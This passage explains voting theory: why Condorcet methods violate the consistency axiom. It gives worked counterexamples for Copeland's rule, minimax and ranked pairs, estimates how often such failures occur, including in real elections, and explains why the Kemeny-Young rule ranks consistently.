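These eight ballots can also be divided into C and 3acb + 2cab. In the second group, a beats c by three votes to two and b by five to none, so a wins there alone. Since a also wins in C, a must be among the winners of the eight, which contradicts the earlier result that c is the only winner. Anonymity allows us to divide the same ballots in two ways without keeping track of who cast them. Unlike the earlier proofs, this one needs the full axiom, since under the one-sided version a and c could both win among the eight.

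### Rules that work below these numbers

These numbers are the smallest possible. For three candidates, Brandt and colleagues found rules that work with one fewer voter in each case.

| Conditions on a Condorcet method | Impossible from | Rules that work below this |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided consistency | 9 voters | a specially built version of minimax |
| Full consistency | 8 voters | the same rule |
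| Full consistency and anonymity | 8 voters | the same rule |
| Full consistency, anonymity and neutrality | 5 voters | Black's rule, leximin, stable voting |

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Leximin, like minimax, elects the candidate with the best worst margin, but it breaks ties by the next-worst margin. Stable voting also narrows down the minimax winners when there are three candidates. All three rules satisfy consistency with up to four voters, while the other Condorcet methods that Brandt and colleagues compare do not.

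A scoring rule can also pick the Condorcet winner consistently when there are at most four voters. According to Brandt's slides, the vector (3, 1, 0) always elects the Condorcet winner alone in elections of this size, and because it is a scoring rule, it is consistent for any number of voters. With five or six voters, the Condorcet winner is still always among its winners, though sometimes in a tie. The only other scoring rule with this property is the one under which all candidates always tie.

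The specially built rule is much less natural. It takes the minimax winners and breaks ties between them by points, but the points depend on the whole ballot as well as the position. A bac ballot gives b 18 points for first place, while a bca ballot gives b only 7. An abc ballot is worth one set of points when there are two, four, six or eight voters and another set otherwise. Brandt and colleagues found the point values by integer linear programming, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities. A computer check confirmed that the rule satisfies full consistency with up to seven voters and the one-sided version with up to eight. The rule is anonymous, but the five-voter theorem means it cannot also be neutral. Its purpose is to show that the proofs with eight and nine voters cannot be made to work with fewer, and it is not a practical proposal for elections.

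### Scoring rules and the Condorcet winner

Since every scoring rule is consistent, the impossibility implies that no scoring rule always elects the Condorcet winner. Condorcet himself had proved this in 1785 for rules that give more points for a higher place, with one profile of 81 voters:

30abc + acb + 29bac + 10bca + 10cab + cba

Candidate a beats b by 41 votes to 40 and c by 60 to 21. But b has 39 first places to a's 31 and 31 second places to a's 39, and each has 11 last places. If a first place is worth s₁ points and a second place s₂, b's score minus a's is 8(s₁ − s₂), so b is ahead whenever a first place is worth more than a second.

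Later authors found smaller profiles that are each a counterexample to many scoring rules. Brandt and colleagues collect these profiles and call them universal counterexamples. In each one below, a is the Condorcet winner.

| Voters | Profile | Places of a (first, second, last) | Places of b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (Fishburn) | 3abc + 2bca + bac + cab | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 1 | b wins if s₁ > s₂ > s₃ |
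| 11 (Stricker) | 4abc + 3bca + 2bac + 2cab | 4, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 2 | b wins if s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ and s₁ > s₃ |
| 5 (Grundbacher) | 2abc + bac + bca + cab | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | a and b tie under every scoring rule |

The seven-voter profile does not cover plurality, under which a and b tie with three first places each. The eleven-voter profile does, and it is smaller than Moulin's seventeen-voter example. The five-voter profile covers every scoring rule, including rules that reward low places and rules that break ties with a second set of scores, because two candidates with identical places always get equal scores. Its ballots are the same as those in Q + R in the five-voter proof.

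This profile does not replace the five-voter proof, because extending the result from scoring rules to all consistent rules requires Young's theorem, which assumes an unlimited supply of voters. Scoring rules can do worse when there are more candidates. The encyclopedia article *Voting Methods* reports a 1974 theorem of Fishburn's that, for any number m ≥ 3 of candidates, there is a profile in which every scoring rule gives at least m − 2 candidates a higher score than the Condorcet winner.

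### How the cycle causes the clash

All the proofs above for ordinary Condorcet winners use the majority cycle. Under an anonymous, neutral and consistent rule, adding the cycle to another group never changes who wins, but it does change the margins. Each copy of abc + bca + cab adds one to the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a. A Condorcet method must elect any Condorcet winner the new margins produce, even when consistency requires the winners to stay the same.

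This gives a general way to construct violations. Take a group in which a beats both rivals and c beats b. Let p be the margin of a over c and q the margin of c over b, and add k copies of the cycle. Then c beats a by k − p and b by q − k, so c becomes the Condorcet winner if p < k < q. In the nine-voter proof, p is 1, q is 3 and k is 2, the smallest positive whole numbers that fit.

The mathematician Donald Saari uses the same idea to defend Borda's choice of b in Condorcet's 81-voter profile. The voters can be divided into three parts:

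| Part | Ballots | Margin of a over b |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of the cycle | 10abc + 10bca + 10cab | +10 |
| One copy of the reverse cycle | acb + cba + bac | −1 |
| The remaining 48 voters | 20abc + 28bac | −8 |
| All 81 voters | | +1 |

In the first two parts, each candidate is first, second and last equally often. Saari argues that these votes cancel out, so the other 48 voters should decide. They prefer b to a by 28 votes to 20. Candidate a is the Condorcet winner only because of the ten copies of the cycle.

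Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki turned the argument into a theorem. They say that a voting method "cancels properly" if adding balanced cycles never makes a winner lose, and they proved that no Condorcet method does. A supporter of Condorcet can reply that cancelling the cycle discards real preferences, since 20 of the 30 voters in the first part do prefer a to b. Borda's approach and Condorcet's differ on whether those votes should count towards a's majority.

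## How do Copeland and minimax fail the test, and how often?

Young and Levenglick's theorem shows that every Condorcet method picks winners inconsistently on some ballots. It does not identify those ballots for a particular method or show whether the method is consistent when it returns whole rankings. Small examples show that Copeland's rule and minimax, two of the simplest Condorcet methods, are inconsistent for both winners and rankings.

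### The two rules

Both rules use only the margins between pairs of candidates. Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for every rival they beat head to head and takes one away for every rival who beats them. A tie adds no points, and the highest score wins. With m candidates, a Condorcet winner scores m − 1 and nobody else can, so Copeland's rule is a Condorcet method. The size of a victory does not affect the score. Some versions give one point for a win and half a point for a tie, which ranks the candidates in the same order.

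Minimax, also called maximin or the Simpson-Kramer rule, finds the lowest of each candidate's head-to-head margins over the others and elects the candidate whose lowest margin is highest. Only a Condorcet winner has a positive lowest margin, so minimax is a Condorcet method too. With three candidates, as Brandt and colleagues note, it elects the same winners as Kemeny-Young and several other well-known methods, so any three-candidate example in which minimax fails the test for winners shows that those methods fail it as well.

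Copeland and minimax each become a ranking rule if they order the candidates by score. When candidates tie, the rule returns every ranking that breaks the tie. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia treat tied scores the same way in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. Minimax is a slightly odd ranking rule. If ten voters all cast the ballot abc, a's worst margin is +10, but b and c both have a worst margin of −10 because both lose to a unanimously. Minimax therefore returns acb as well as abc, even though every voter prefers b to c.

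### How to run the test

To test a rule for winners on a given set of ballots:

1. Split the ballots into two groups and work out the winners in each.
2. Find the candidates who win in both groups. If there are none, this split gives no information.
3. Work out the winners when all the ballots are counted together.
4. Compare the sets from steps 2 and 3. If they differ at all, the rule violates the axiom.

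The test for rankings is the same, except that it compares the returned rankings instead of the winners. A split can pass one version and fail the other, so both are worth running.

One failed split proves that a rule is inconsistent, but testing splits can never prove that a rule is consistent, because there is no limit to the number of voters. The specially built version of minimax, for example, never fails with up to seven voters but must fail with eight. Proving consistency requires a general argument, such as the one that scoring rules add up points. To show that Copeland or minimax is inconsistent, one can work with margins alone, without writing out ballots.

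### Fifteen ballots that refute both rules

Take these two groups:

- Group one: 4abc + 3bca + 3cab
- Group two: 3acb + 2cba

| | a over b | b over c | c over a | Worst margins of a, b, c | Minimax winner | Copeland winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | +4 | +4 | +2 | −2, −4, −4 | a | a, b, c |
| Group two | +1 | −5 | −1 | +1, −5, −1 | a | a |
| Together | +5 | −1 | +1 | −1, −5, +1 | c | c |

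Under minimax, a wins alone in both groups and should win alone when they merge. Under Copeland's rule, group one is a three-way tie because each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other. Group two elects a, so a is the only shared winner and should again win alone. But in the merged group, c beats both a and b by eight votes to seven, so both rules elect c.

The same ballots show that both rules fail consistency for rankings. Copeland returns all six rankings for group one and only acb for group two. Minimax returns abc and acb for group one, because b and c tie for second, and only acb for group two. Under either rule, acb is the only ranking the two groups share, so consistency requires acb for the merged ballots. Both rules return cab instead.

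Minimax fails even without the tie in group one. Adding one abc ballot and one cab ballot to that group raises the margin of a over b to 6 and leaves the other two margins unchanged. The worst margins of a, b and c in group one are then −2, −6 and −4, so minimax returns only acb. Group two still gives acb, but the seventeen voters together still give cab.

Minimax fails because a candidate's worst margins in two groups don't necessarily add up to its worst margin in the merged group. In the original fifteen ballots, a does worst against c in group one, with a margin of −2, and has a margin of +1 over c in group two, so its merged margin against c is −1. Candidate c loses to b by 4 in group one, but every voter in group two ranks c above b, which more than cancels that loss. It loses to a by 1 in group two, but its margin of 2 over a in group one outweighs that loss, so c beats both rivals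 in the merged group. In general, a candidate's worst margin in the merged group is at least the sum of its worst margins in the two groups, and it can be much higher if the worst rival changes from one group to the other.

With three candidates, a candidate who wins under minimax in both groups always has at least an average Borda score in the merged group, so merging never takes victory from a candidate who is weak by Borda's measure. Suppose a wins under minimax in one group. If nobody beats a, neither of a's margins is negative. If a loses to c by k votes, then a must beat b by at least k, because otherwise b or c would have a better worst margin than a. Either way, a's two margins add up to at least zero, which is the same as having at least an average Borda score. Borda scores add when groups merge, so a's merged score is at least average too. In the fifteen ballots, a loses under minimax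 despite having the highest Borda score of the three.

### Copeland's rule, with ties and without

Copeland's rule is much more prone to ties than minimax, and in the fifteen-ballot example all the candidates tie in group one. A supporter could object that a real election has to break such a tie. If b had won a random draw, the two groups would have had no winner in common, and the test would not have applied.

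The smallest example, from Brandt and colleagues, also depends on ties and takes only four voters. Group one is abc + bac. The candidates a and b tie with each other and both beat c, so Copeland elects a and b and returns the rankings abc and bac. Group two is abc + bca. The only head-to-head victory is b's over c, so b scores 1, a scores 0 and c scores −1. Copeland elects b and returns bac. Consistency therefore requires the four ballots together to elect only b and return only bac. But a and b are still tied with each other, and both now beat c, so Copeland elects both and returns both abc and bac. This violates the full axiom for winners and for rankings, but not the one-sided version, because b is still among the winners and bac is still among the rankings.

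Minimax also has a four-voter failure, in which the ballot acb is merged with the majority cycle abc + bca + cab. The cycle elects all three candidates and the single ballot elects a, so consistency requires a to win alone. But a and c both win the merged election, since neither loses a pairwise contest.

Examples like these are fragile. Even with a thousand copies of the four ballots that refute Copeland, adding one voter who ranks the candidates bac to group one breaks the tie between a and b. Then b wins in every group and in the merged group, and the violation disappears. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) defines a sturdier kind of counterexample, called strict, in which several groups elect the same candidate, the merged group elects a different one, and small changes to the ballots don't change any of these results.

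Copeland's rule has a counterexample of this kind with five candidates and twelve voters:

- Group one: abcde + bacde + bcaed + caedb + 2debac + edcba
- Group two: abdec + 2cabde + bedca + edcba

| Pair | Group one | Group two | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | b by 3 | a by 1 | b by 2 |
| b and c | b by 3 | c by 1 | b by 2 |
| b and d | d by 1 | b by 3 | b by 2 |
| b and e | e by 1 | b by 3 | b by 2 |
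| a and c | a by 1 | c by 3 | c by 2 |
| a and d | a by 1 | a by 1 | a by 2 |
| a and e | a by 1 | a by 1 | a by 2 |
| c and d | c by 1 | d by 1 | tie |
| c and e | c by 1 | e by 1 | tie |
| d and e | d by 1 | d by 1 | d by 2 |

In each group, a beats three rivals and loses to one, for a score of 2. Candidates b, c and d score 0, and e scores −2. So a wins alone in both groups, and neither group has any head-to-head ties. In the merged group, b beats everyone and wins with a score of 4, while a drops to 0.

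In each group, b wins two comparisons by 3 and loses two by 1. Copeland's rule scores that as an even record, because it counts only who won each comparison. When the groups merge, the margins add, and b's large wins outweigh its narrow losses. The opposite happens to a, who wins three comparisons narrowly in each group and loses one by 3.

The example also shows that Copeland's rule for rankings fails consistency. The rule returns the same six rankings for both groups, with a first, e last and b, c and d in any order between them. For the merged group it returns bacde and bcade, neither of which is among the six.

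If each ballot is copied many times, the example survives changes to some of the ballots. With a thousand copies of each, group one has 7,000 voters, group two has 5,000, and every margin within a group is at least 1,000. Changing one ballot moves a margin by at most 2, so a would still win both groups if up to 499 voters in each changed their ballots in any way. In the merged group, b beats every other candidate by 2,000, so b would still beat them all if up to 499 ballots changed in total. The ties between c and d and between c and e might break, but that would not affect b's lead.

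Five candidates is the smallest number for which Copeland's rule can fail in this way. Suppose there are four candidates and no head-to-head ties. Each candidate scores 3, 1, −1 or −3, and the scores add up to zero. If one candidate led alone with a score of 1, the other three would have at most −1 each and the total would be negative. A sole winner must therefore have a score of 3, which makes them the Condorcet winner. The same holds for three candidates. Two groups that elect the same sole winner therefore have the same Condorcet winner, so they cannot produce a violation.

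### Why ballots with the right margins exist

A table like the one above is much easier to find by choosing margins than by choosing ballots, and the theorem of McGarvey and Debord justifies this approach.

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012, first presented in 2005) constructs the margins from pairs of ballots. Raising the margin of a over b by 2 takes two voters. One ranks a first, b second and everyone else after them in some order. The other ranks everyone else in the reverse order, followed by a and then b. The two voters agree that a is better than b and disagree about every other pair, so no other margin changes. Repeating this produces any pattern of even margins. For odd margins, the construction starts with a single ballot, which makes every margin 1 in one direction or the other, and then adds pairs until the margins are right.

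Starting from the ballot abcde, this recipe takes eleven voters to produce the margins of group one in the five-candidate example. Fewer voters are enough if some pairs of ballots adjust more than one margin. For example, debac and bcaed agree only that b is better than a and better than c, so adding them raises b's margins over both. Pairs like this reduce group one to seven voters and group two to five.

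### Minimax rankings when the winner stays the same

Minimax can also reshuffle the lower places while the same candidate wins throughout. Consider these seventeen ballots:

- Group one: 5abc + 4bca + 3cab
- Group two: abc + 3acb + bac

| | a over b | b over c | c over a | Worst margins of a, b, c | Minimax ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | +4 | +6 | +2 | −2, −4, −6 | abc |
| Group two | +3 | −1 | −5 | +3, −3, −5 | abc |
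| Together | +7 | +5 | −3 | +3, −7, −5 | acb |

Candidate a wins in both groups and in the merged group, so there is no violation for winners. There is a violation for rankings, because each group returns only abc but the merged group returns acb. In both groups b's worst loss is to a, so these losses add up in full, from 4 and 3 to 7. The worst loss for c is to b in group one and to a in group two, and each of these shrinks when the groups merge.

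In the merged group, candidate a beats both rivals and b beats c by eleven votes to six, so the majorities form the order abc. Minimax still ranks c above b, because b's loss to a is the largest defeat. Copeland's rule returns abc, since it always follows the majorities when they form a consistent order, but it also fails the test on this split. It returns all six rankings for group one, whose majorities form a cycle, and acb for group two, so consistency requires acb for the merged group.

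### Conitzer and Sandholm's counterexamples

Conitzer and Sandholm studied which voting rules can be interpreted as statistical estimates of a correct outcome. A rule that fails the test cannot be such an estimate, so they looked for counterexamples. Their examples for Copeland and minimax each show that the rule fails both for winners and for rankings. In each example, the rule gives the same single ranking for two groups of voters.

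The Copeland example uses five candidates. In both groups a, b, c, d and e score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, but in the merged group a and b trade places, so b wins. These groups must contain some head-to-head ties, because each candidate has four rivals and can only have an odd score if an odd number of their comparisons are ties. Any example in which Copeland returns the same single ranking for both groups needs such ties. Without them, each candidate beats everyone ranked below them, so two groups with the same ranking have the same majorities, and merging them changes nothing. The twelve-voter example avoids head-to-head ties by letting b, c and d share the same score.

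Their minimax example has four candidates. In each group, the worst defeats of a, b, c and d are by 6, 8, 10 and 12 votes, so minimax ranks them abcd. In the merged group, the worst defeats are by 4, 8, 2 and 6 votes, so the ranking is cadb. The seventeen-voter version of the first example shows that three candidates are enough for this kind of failure.

They also show that ranked pairs, another Condorcet method, fails the test. Ranked pairs sorts the head-to-head results from strongest to weakest and locks them in one at a time, skipping any that would contradict those already locked. The margins below follow the order in which the results are locked in their proof.

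| Result | Group one | Group two | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| d over a | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| c over d | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| a over c | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| b over d | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| a over b | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| b over c | 6 | 4 | 10 |

In group one, ranked pairs locks b over d and then a over b. That puts a above d, so it skips d over a. It then locks b over c and c over d, and the ranking is abcd. In group two, it locks a over c and c over d, which again puts a above d. It skips d over a, locks the remaining two results and returns abcd again. In the merged group, d over a is the strongest result, so ranked pairs locks it first. It then locks c over d, which puts c above a, so it skips a over c. It locks b over d, skips a over b, locks b over c and returns bcda, which ranks a last even though a came first in both groups.

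Here d beats a in both groups, but a different chain overrides that result in each, through b in group one and through c in group two. Merging the groups adds the two victories of d over a, while each chain becomes weaker relative to their sum. An example for rankings needs at least four candidates because with three, ties aside, ranked pairs returns the same rankings as Kemeny-Young.

A voting rule can be inconsistent for winners but consistent for rankings. Conitzer and Sandholm give a counterexample for the winners of instant-runoff voting, but the rule is consistent for rankings if it ranks candidates in reverse order of elimination and there are no ties. If two groups eliminate the candidates in the same order, the first candidate eliminated has the fewest first choices in each group, and so in the merged group as well. The same applies in every later round, so the merged group produces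 the same ranking. Conitzer and colleagues found that the rule becomes inconsistent for rankings under one natural way of handling ties, which is to return every ranking that some choice of tie-breaks would produce.

### How often do the failures happen?

There are two ways to measure how often a rule fails. One is to draw two groups of ballots at random and check whether they share a winner who loses when the groups are merged. The other is to take one electorate and check whether any way of splitting it produces a violation. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) distinguishes the two approaches, which give very different answers.

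Most of the theoretical work draws groups at random from one of two models. Under impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to pick any of the possible rankings. Under impartial anonymous culture, every possible set of ballot totals is equally likely, so lopsided elections come up much more often. Courtin, Mbih and Moyouwou (2012), in *Are Condorcet procedures so bad according to the reinforcement axiom?*, applied both models to Condorcet methods. *The reinforcement axiom under sequential positional rules* proves that every rule that eliminates candidates round by round using position scores can violate the axiom, and estimates how often by simulation and by a calculation technique due to Fishburn and Gehrlein. Heilmaier (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for Few Candidates*, analyses minimax and Black's rule with an exact method. The conditions for a violation can be written as linear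 inequalities on the numbers of each ballot, so the frequency follows from counting the whole-number points inside a many-sided solid. With two groups of fixed size and six kinds of ballot, that solid has ten dimensions.

An upper bound for the three-candidate case is much easier to get. A Condorcet method can violate the axiom only if at least one group has no Condorcet winner. The probability that a large group has none is one in sixteen under impartial anonymous culture and about 8.8% under impartial culture. At least one of two independent groups therefore lacks a Condorcet winner in about 12% of cases under the anonymous model and about 17% under impartial culture. For minimax, the two groups must also elect the same candidate, which happens one third of the time because the models treat all three candidates alike. Minimax therefore violates the axiom in at most about 4% of pairs of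 groups under the anonymous model and 6% under impartial culture. The true figures must be lower, since merging the groups also has to change the result. For Copeland's rule, the upper bounds stay at about 12% and 17%, because all three candidates tie in a cycle and the two groups therefore always share a winner.

These models assume that no candidate is more popular than another, that voters have no common reasons for their rankings, and that the two groups resemble each other no more than two random draws do. Real districts vote on the same candidates, who have reputations, and the districts often lean in the same or in opposite directions. Plassmann and Tideman (2014), in *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, argue that researchers chose such models for mathematical convenience. In earlier work they had compared twelve models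 with rankings from actual elections and surveys. A spatial model, in which voters prefer the candidates closest to them, fitted far better than the rest.

They used it to simulate sixteen million three-candidate elections, with between 10 and 1,000,001 voters. All seven Condorcet methods they tested, including Copeland and Kemeny-Young, produced the paradox at least once. They broke ties at random and counted a violation even when only a tie-break caused it, which matters most in small electorates. Their main result is that Black's rule and Nanson's rule produce anomalies less often than the others, but their combined tally of anomalies excludes this paradox.

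The rates are far higher if we count every election that could be split to produce a failure, though the evidence from real ballots on this concerns instant-runoff voting. McCune and Wilson worked out exactly when a three-candidate electorate can be split so that a losing candidate wins both parts. Such a split practically always exists under impartial culture. It exists in about 25% of elections under impartial anonymous culture, and in about 17% in a model with voters and candidates on a line. They also examined 416 real elections from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association. Such a split existed in 19 of the 132 elections with exactly three candidates, and in 103 of all 416 when each was reduced to its last three candidates.

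This can easily happen when candidates are close, as in a 2022 race for the Alaska Senate. Cathy Giessel won with 5,653 first choices, against 5,535 for Roger Holland and 5,521 for Roselynn Cacy. One can split the ballots so that Holland wins both parts, or another way so that Cacy does.

No comparable count of real elections exists for Copeland or minimax, but the impartial-culture case is easy to work out. In a very large electorate, the six rankings are almost equally common. If the abc, bca and cab ballots form one group and the rest form another, each group has a majority cycle, so Copeland elects all three candidates in both. If the whole electorate has a Condorcet winner, as it does about 91% of the time, Copeland elects that candidate alone and violates the axiom.

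Splits that make minimax fail are harder to find. By the earlier argument about Borda scores, a losing candidate can win both parts only if their score in the whole electorate is at least average. An above-average score is also sufficient when there are many ballots with each of the six rankings. Suppose a loses to c by k votes but beats b by more than k. Group one can be chosen so that c beats a by slightly more than k, a beats b by a slightly larger margin that is still smaller than in the whole electorate, and b beats c heavily. Then a wins group one under minimax and beats both rivals in group two. With three candidates, either one or two have an above-average Borda score, and minimax is vulnerable when two do. Reversing every ballot turns one case into the other, so under impartial culture each has a probability of one half. Minimax is therefore vulnerable to some split in about half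 of these electorates, compared with practically all of them for instant-runoff voting.

Most of these splits sort voters by how they voted, which no district boundary does. McCune and Wilson therefore ran a second search that kept every precinct whole. Only 9 of the 304 elections with precinct data (3%) had a split of this kind. Some of these splits were quite natural. For example, in a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, Nick Resnick won the district's two northernmost precincts and also won the rest of the district, but lost the election.

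The strangest case was the 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives. Nick Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated first, although he beat both Mary Peltola and Sarah Palin head to head. Alaska's state House districts can be divided into two parts in hundreds of ways so that Begich wins both parts under instant-runoff voting. None of these splits makes Copeland or minimax fail the test, because both would have elected Begich statewide.

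## How does Kemeny-Young follow majorities and still rank consistently?

Scoring rules are consistent because, when two groups of voters merge, each candidate's total is the sum of its totals in the two groups. Copeland's rule and minimax also give each candidate a score, but those scores don't add in this way. The Kemeny-Young rule scores whole rankings instead of candidates. A ranking's score does add across groups, and it depends only on the head-to-head margins, so the rule can be consistent and also follow majorities.

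### Three equivalent definitions

The distance between a possible collective ranking and a ballot is the number of pairs of candidates that they put in opposite orders. For example, abc and bca order a and b differently, and a and c differently, but both put b above c, so they are 2 apart. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring candidates that turns one ranking into the other. With three candidates, the six rankings form a circle: abc, acb, cab, cba, bca, bac and back to abc. The distance between two rankings is the number of steps along the shorter way round, so abc and its reverse cba are 3 apart.

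The Kemeny-Young rule returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots, or every such ranking if several tie. The distance between a ranking and a ballot is the number of pairs of candidates they order differently.

It makes no difference if one counts agreements instead. With n voters and m candidates there are n × m(m − 1)/2 individual comparisons, and each one either agrees or disagrees with a given ranking. The ranking with the fewest disagreements therefore has the most agreements. It also has the largest difference between the two counts, which is easy to compute from margins. For each pair of candidates, agreements minus disagreements is the margin of the higher-ranked candidate over the lower-ranked one. The score of a ranking r in a profile P is therefore

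S(r, P) = the sum of the margins of x over y, for every pair in which r puts x above y.

Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, counts the agreements in one of Condorcet's examples. Of sixty voters, 33 prefer a to b, 42 prefer b to c and 35 prefer c to a, so the majorities form a cycle.

| Ranking | Agreements | Disagreements | Margin score |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| acb | 76 | 104 | −28 |
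| cab | 86 | 94 | −8 |
| cba | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| bca | 104 | 76 | 28 |
| bac | 94 | 86 | 8 |

The winning ranking is bca in all three counts. It agrees with the majorities for b over c and for c over a, and goes against the smallest one, for a over b. Condorcet also recommended dropping the smallest majority in a cycle of three and keeping the other two.

Condorcet's instructions for four or more candidates are ambiguous. Monjardet, in *"Mathématique Sociale" and Mathematics*, follows a reading by the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, who wrote about Condorcet in 1952. On this reading, Condorcet wanted the ranking whose pairwise comparisons have the most votes in total, which is the Kemeny-Young ranking. In Monjardet's example, seven voters compare four candidates. Everyone prefers a to d, and majorities of five to two prefer b to a, b to d and c to b. Majorities of four to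 three prefer a to c and d to c. The best ranking is cbad, which agrees with 28 of the voters' 42 pairwise comparisons. It overrides both four-to-three majorities and keeps all the larger ones.

### The median and the mean

Kemeny came to the rule from statistics. He wanted to find the consensus of experts who had each ranked the same alternatives, and he began by asking how to measure the distance between two rankings. He listed conditions that such a measure should meet and showed that only one measure meets them all. For rankings without ties, it is the count of disagreements above, up to a constant factor. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, found that the result still holds without one of Kemeny's five conditions, reducibility.

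Kemeny proposed two ways to define a consensus using the distances between rankings, both borrowed from statistics, and did not choose between them. A median ranking minimises the sum of its distances to the ballots, as the median of a list of numbers does for the numbers. A mean ranking minimises the sum of the squared distances, as the mean does for numbers.

The two can differ even in a very small electorate. Suppose three voters cast abc and two cast bca.

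| Ranking | Distance to abc | Distance to bca | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| bac | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| bca | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The other three rankings do worse on both totals. The median is abc, the ranking submitted by the three-voter majority. The mean is bac, which is one step from every ballot but ranks b above a, although three of the five voters prefer a to b.

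Young and Levenglick chose the median because, they argued, a method of collective decision-making should respect majorities, and the median does so while the mean does not. Kemeny had not mentioned this property, which Levenglick pointed out in a 1975 paper. Young and Levenglick also thought that Kemeny had applied his axioms to the wrong object. Voters care about how the rule behaves, which a list of desirable properties for the distance does not settle.

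Monjardet reports that H. D. Brunk and W. L. Hays each proposed the median ranking in 1960, independently of Kemeny and in different terms. He also reports that Marc Barbut proved in 1966 that the median ranking is the one with the most pairwise votes supporting it. Monjardet thinks Kemeny's name stuck because Kemeny's book with J. Laurie Snell on mathematical models in the social sciences was successful. By 1990 Monjardet had listed twenty-two equivalent formulations of the median ranking.

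### Why a Condorcet winner always comes first

Suppose a ranking puts y directly above x, although x beats y by k votes. Swapping x and y leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. This pair's contribution to the score changes from −k to +k, so the score rises by 2k. Kemeny-Young therefore cannot return the original ranking, because its score was not the highest.

A Condorcet winner x comes first in every ranking the rule returns. In any other ranking, x beats the candidate directly above it, and the rule never returns a ranking where that happens. By the same argument, a candidate who loses to every rival always comes last. If the majorities contain no ties and no cycles, they form a complete order, and the rule returns only that order, because no other ranking has a positive margin for every pair.

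Young and Levenglick use this fact about neighbours to define when a ranking rule follows majorities. The rule must never put a candidate directly above one who beats them head to head. If two candidates tie and are next to each other in a returned ranking, the rule must also return the ranking with the two swapped. Kemeny-Young meets the second requirement because swapping tied neighbours leaves the ranking's score unchanged.

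The definition only concerns candidates who are next to each other in a ranking. It could hardly cover every pair, because no ranking can respect every majority in a cycle. In Condorcet's sixty-voter example, the ranking bca puts b above a, although a majority prefers a to b. The definition allows this because c is between them, and majorities prefer b to c and c to a.

The mean fails both requirements. In the five-voter example, it puts b directly above a, even though a beats b by three votes to two. On the two ballots abc and cba, every pair ties, so a rule that follows majorities must allow every swap and return all six rankings. The median returns all six because each has a total distance of 3 from the ballots. The mean returns only the four rankings in between, because their squared distances add up to 5, compared with 9 for abc and cba.

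### Why the rankings are consistent

The fifteen ballots in the counterexample to Copeland's rule and minimax also illustrate Kemeny-Young. Group one casts 4abc + 3bca + 3cab, and group two casts 3acb + 2cba. Each entry below is the sum of a ranking's three pairwise margins. For abc in group one, the margins are +4 for a over b, +4 for b over c and −2 for a over c, which sum to 6.

| Ranking | Score in group one | Score in group two | Score together |
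|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| acb | −2 | 7 | 5 |
| cab | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| cba | −6 | 3 | −3 |
| bca | 2 | −7 | −5 |
| bac | −2 | −5 | −7 |

In every row, the last number is the sum of the two before it, because margins add when groups merge and a ranking's score is a sum of margins. In symbols, S(r, P + Q) = S(r, P) + S(r, Q) for every ranking r.

Suppose two groups share at least one Kemeny-Young ranking, r. Any other ranking s scores at most as much as r in each group. Scores add when the groups merge, so s also scores at most as much as r in the merged group, and r is one of that group's outcomes. If s was an outcome in both groups, it ties with r in each and therefore in total, so it is also an outcome of the merged group. If s was not an outcome in one of the groups, it scored strictly less than r there and no more than r in the other, so its total is lower and it is not an outcome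 of the merged group. The merged group's outcomes are therefore exactly the rankings the two groups share, as the full axiom requires.

This proof is the same as the one for scoring rules, with rankings in place of candidates. In *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*, Zwicker (2016) makes the parallel exact by defining a wider family of scoring rules in which each ballot awards points to rankings. Under Kemeny-Young, a ballot gives a ranking one point for each pair on which they agree. Ordinary scoring rules also belong to this family when they return rankings.

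*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* notes that the proof works for any rule that minimises a sum of distances, however distance is measured. It does not work for a rule that minimises the largest distance to any single ballot. Given the ballots abc and cba, such a rule returns the other four rankings, each at most 2 away from either ballot. Given a single acb ballot, it returns acb. Consistency would require the rule to return only acb for the three ballots together, but it returns acb, bac and cab, each at most 2 away from every ballot.

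Squared distances also add up across groups, so the mean is consistent for rankings too, and consistency gives no reason to prefer the median. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, think Young and Levenglick dismissed the mean too quickly. They imagine a traveller who wants a website to sort hotels by price, reviews and location, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The median is just the ranking by price, because a ranking with more than half the weight always wins. Under the mean, good reviews can make up for a high price.

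When there are only two different rankings, the mean divides the pairs they order differently in proportion to their weights, up to rounding. Lederer and colleagues prove that it is the only neutral, continuous and consistent ranking rule that does this. In the five-voter example, abc and bca have 60% and 40% of the votes and order two pairs differently. Their shares are 1.2 and 0.8 pairs, which both round to one, so the mean agrees with each ranking on one of the two pairs.

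The choice between median and mean depends on whether a majority should decide the whole ranking or only a part proportional to its size. Lederer and colleagues accept the majority principle for elections and for questions with a correct answer, but doubt that it suits a group of friends ranking restaurants.

### How the rule avoids the impossibility

The five-voter proof that Condorcet methods pick winners inconsistently shows how a ranking rule can avoid the contradiction. In the proof, a winner rule must elect a and b on the two ballots abc and bac, and all three candidates on the three ballots that form a majority cycle. Consistency then requires it to elect both a and b on the five ballots combined, but a is the Condorcet winner of those ballots.

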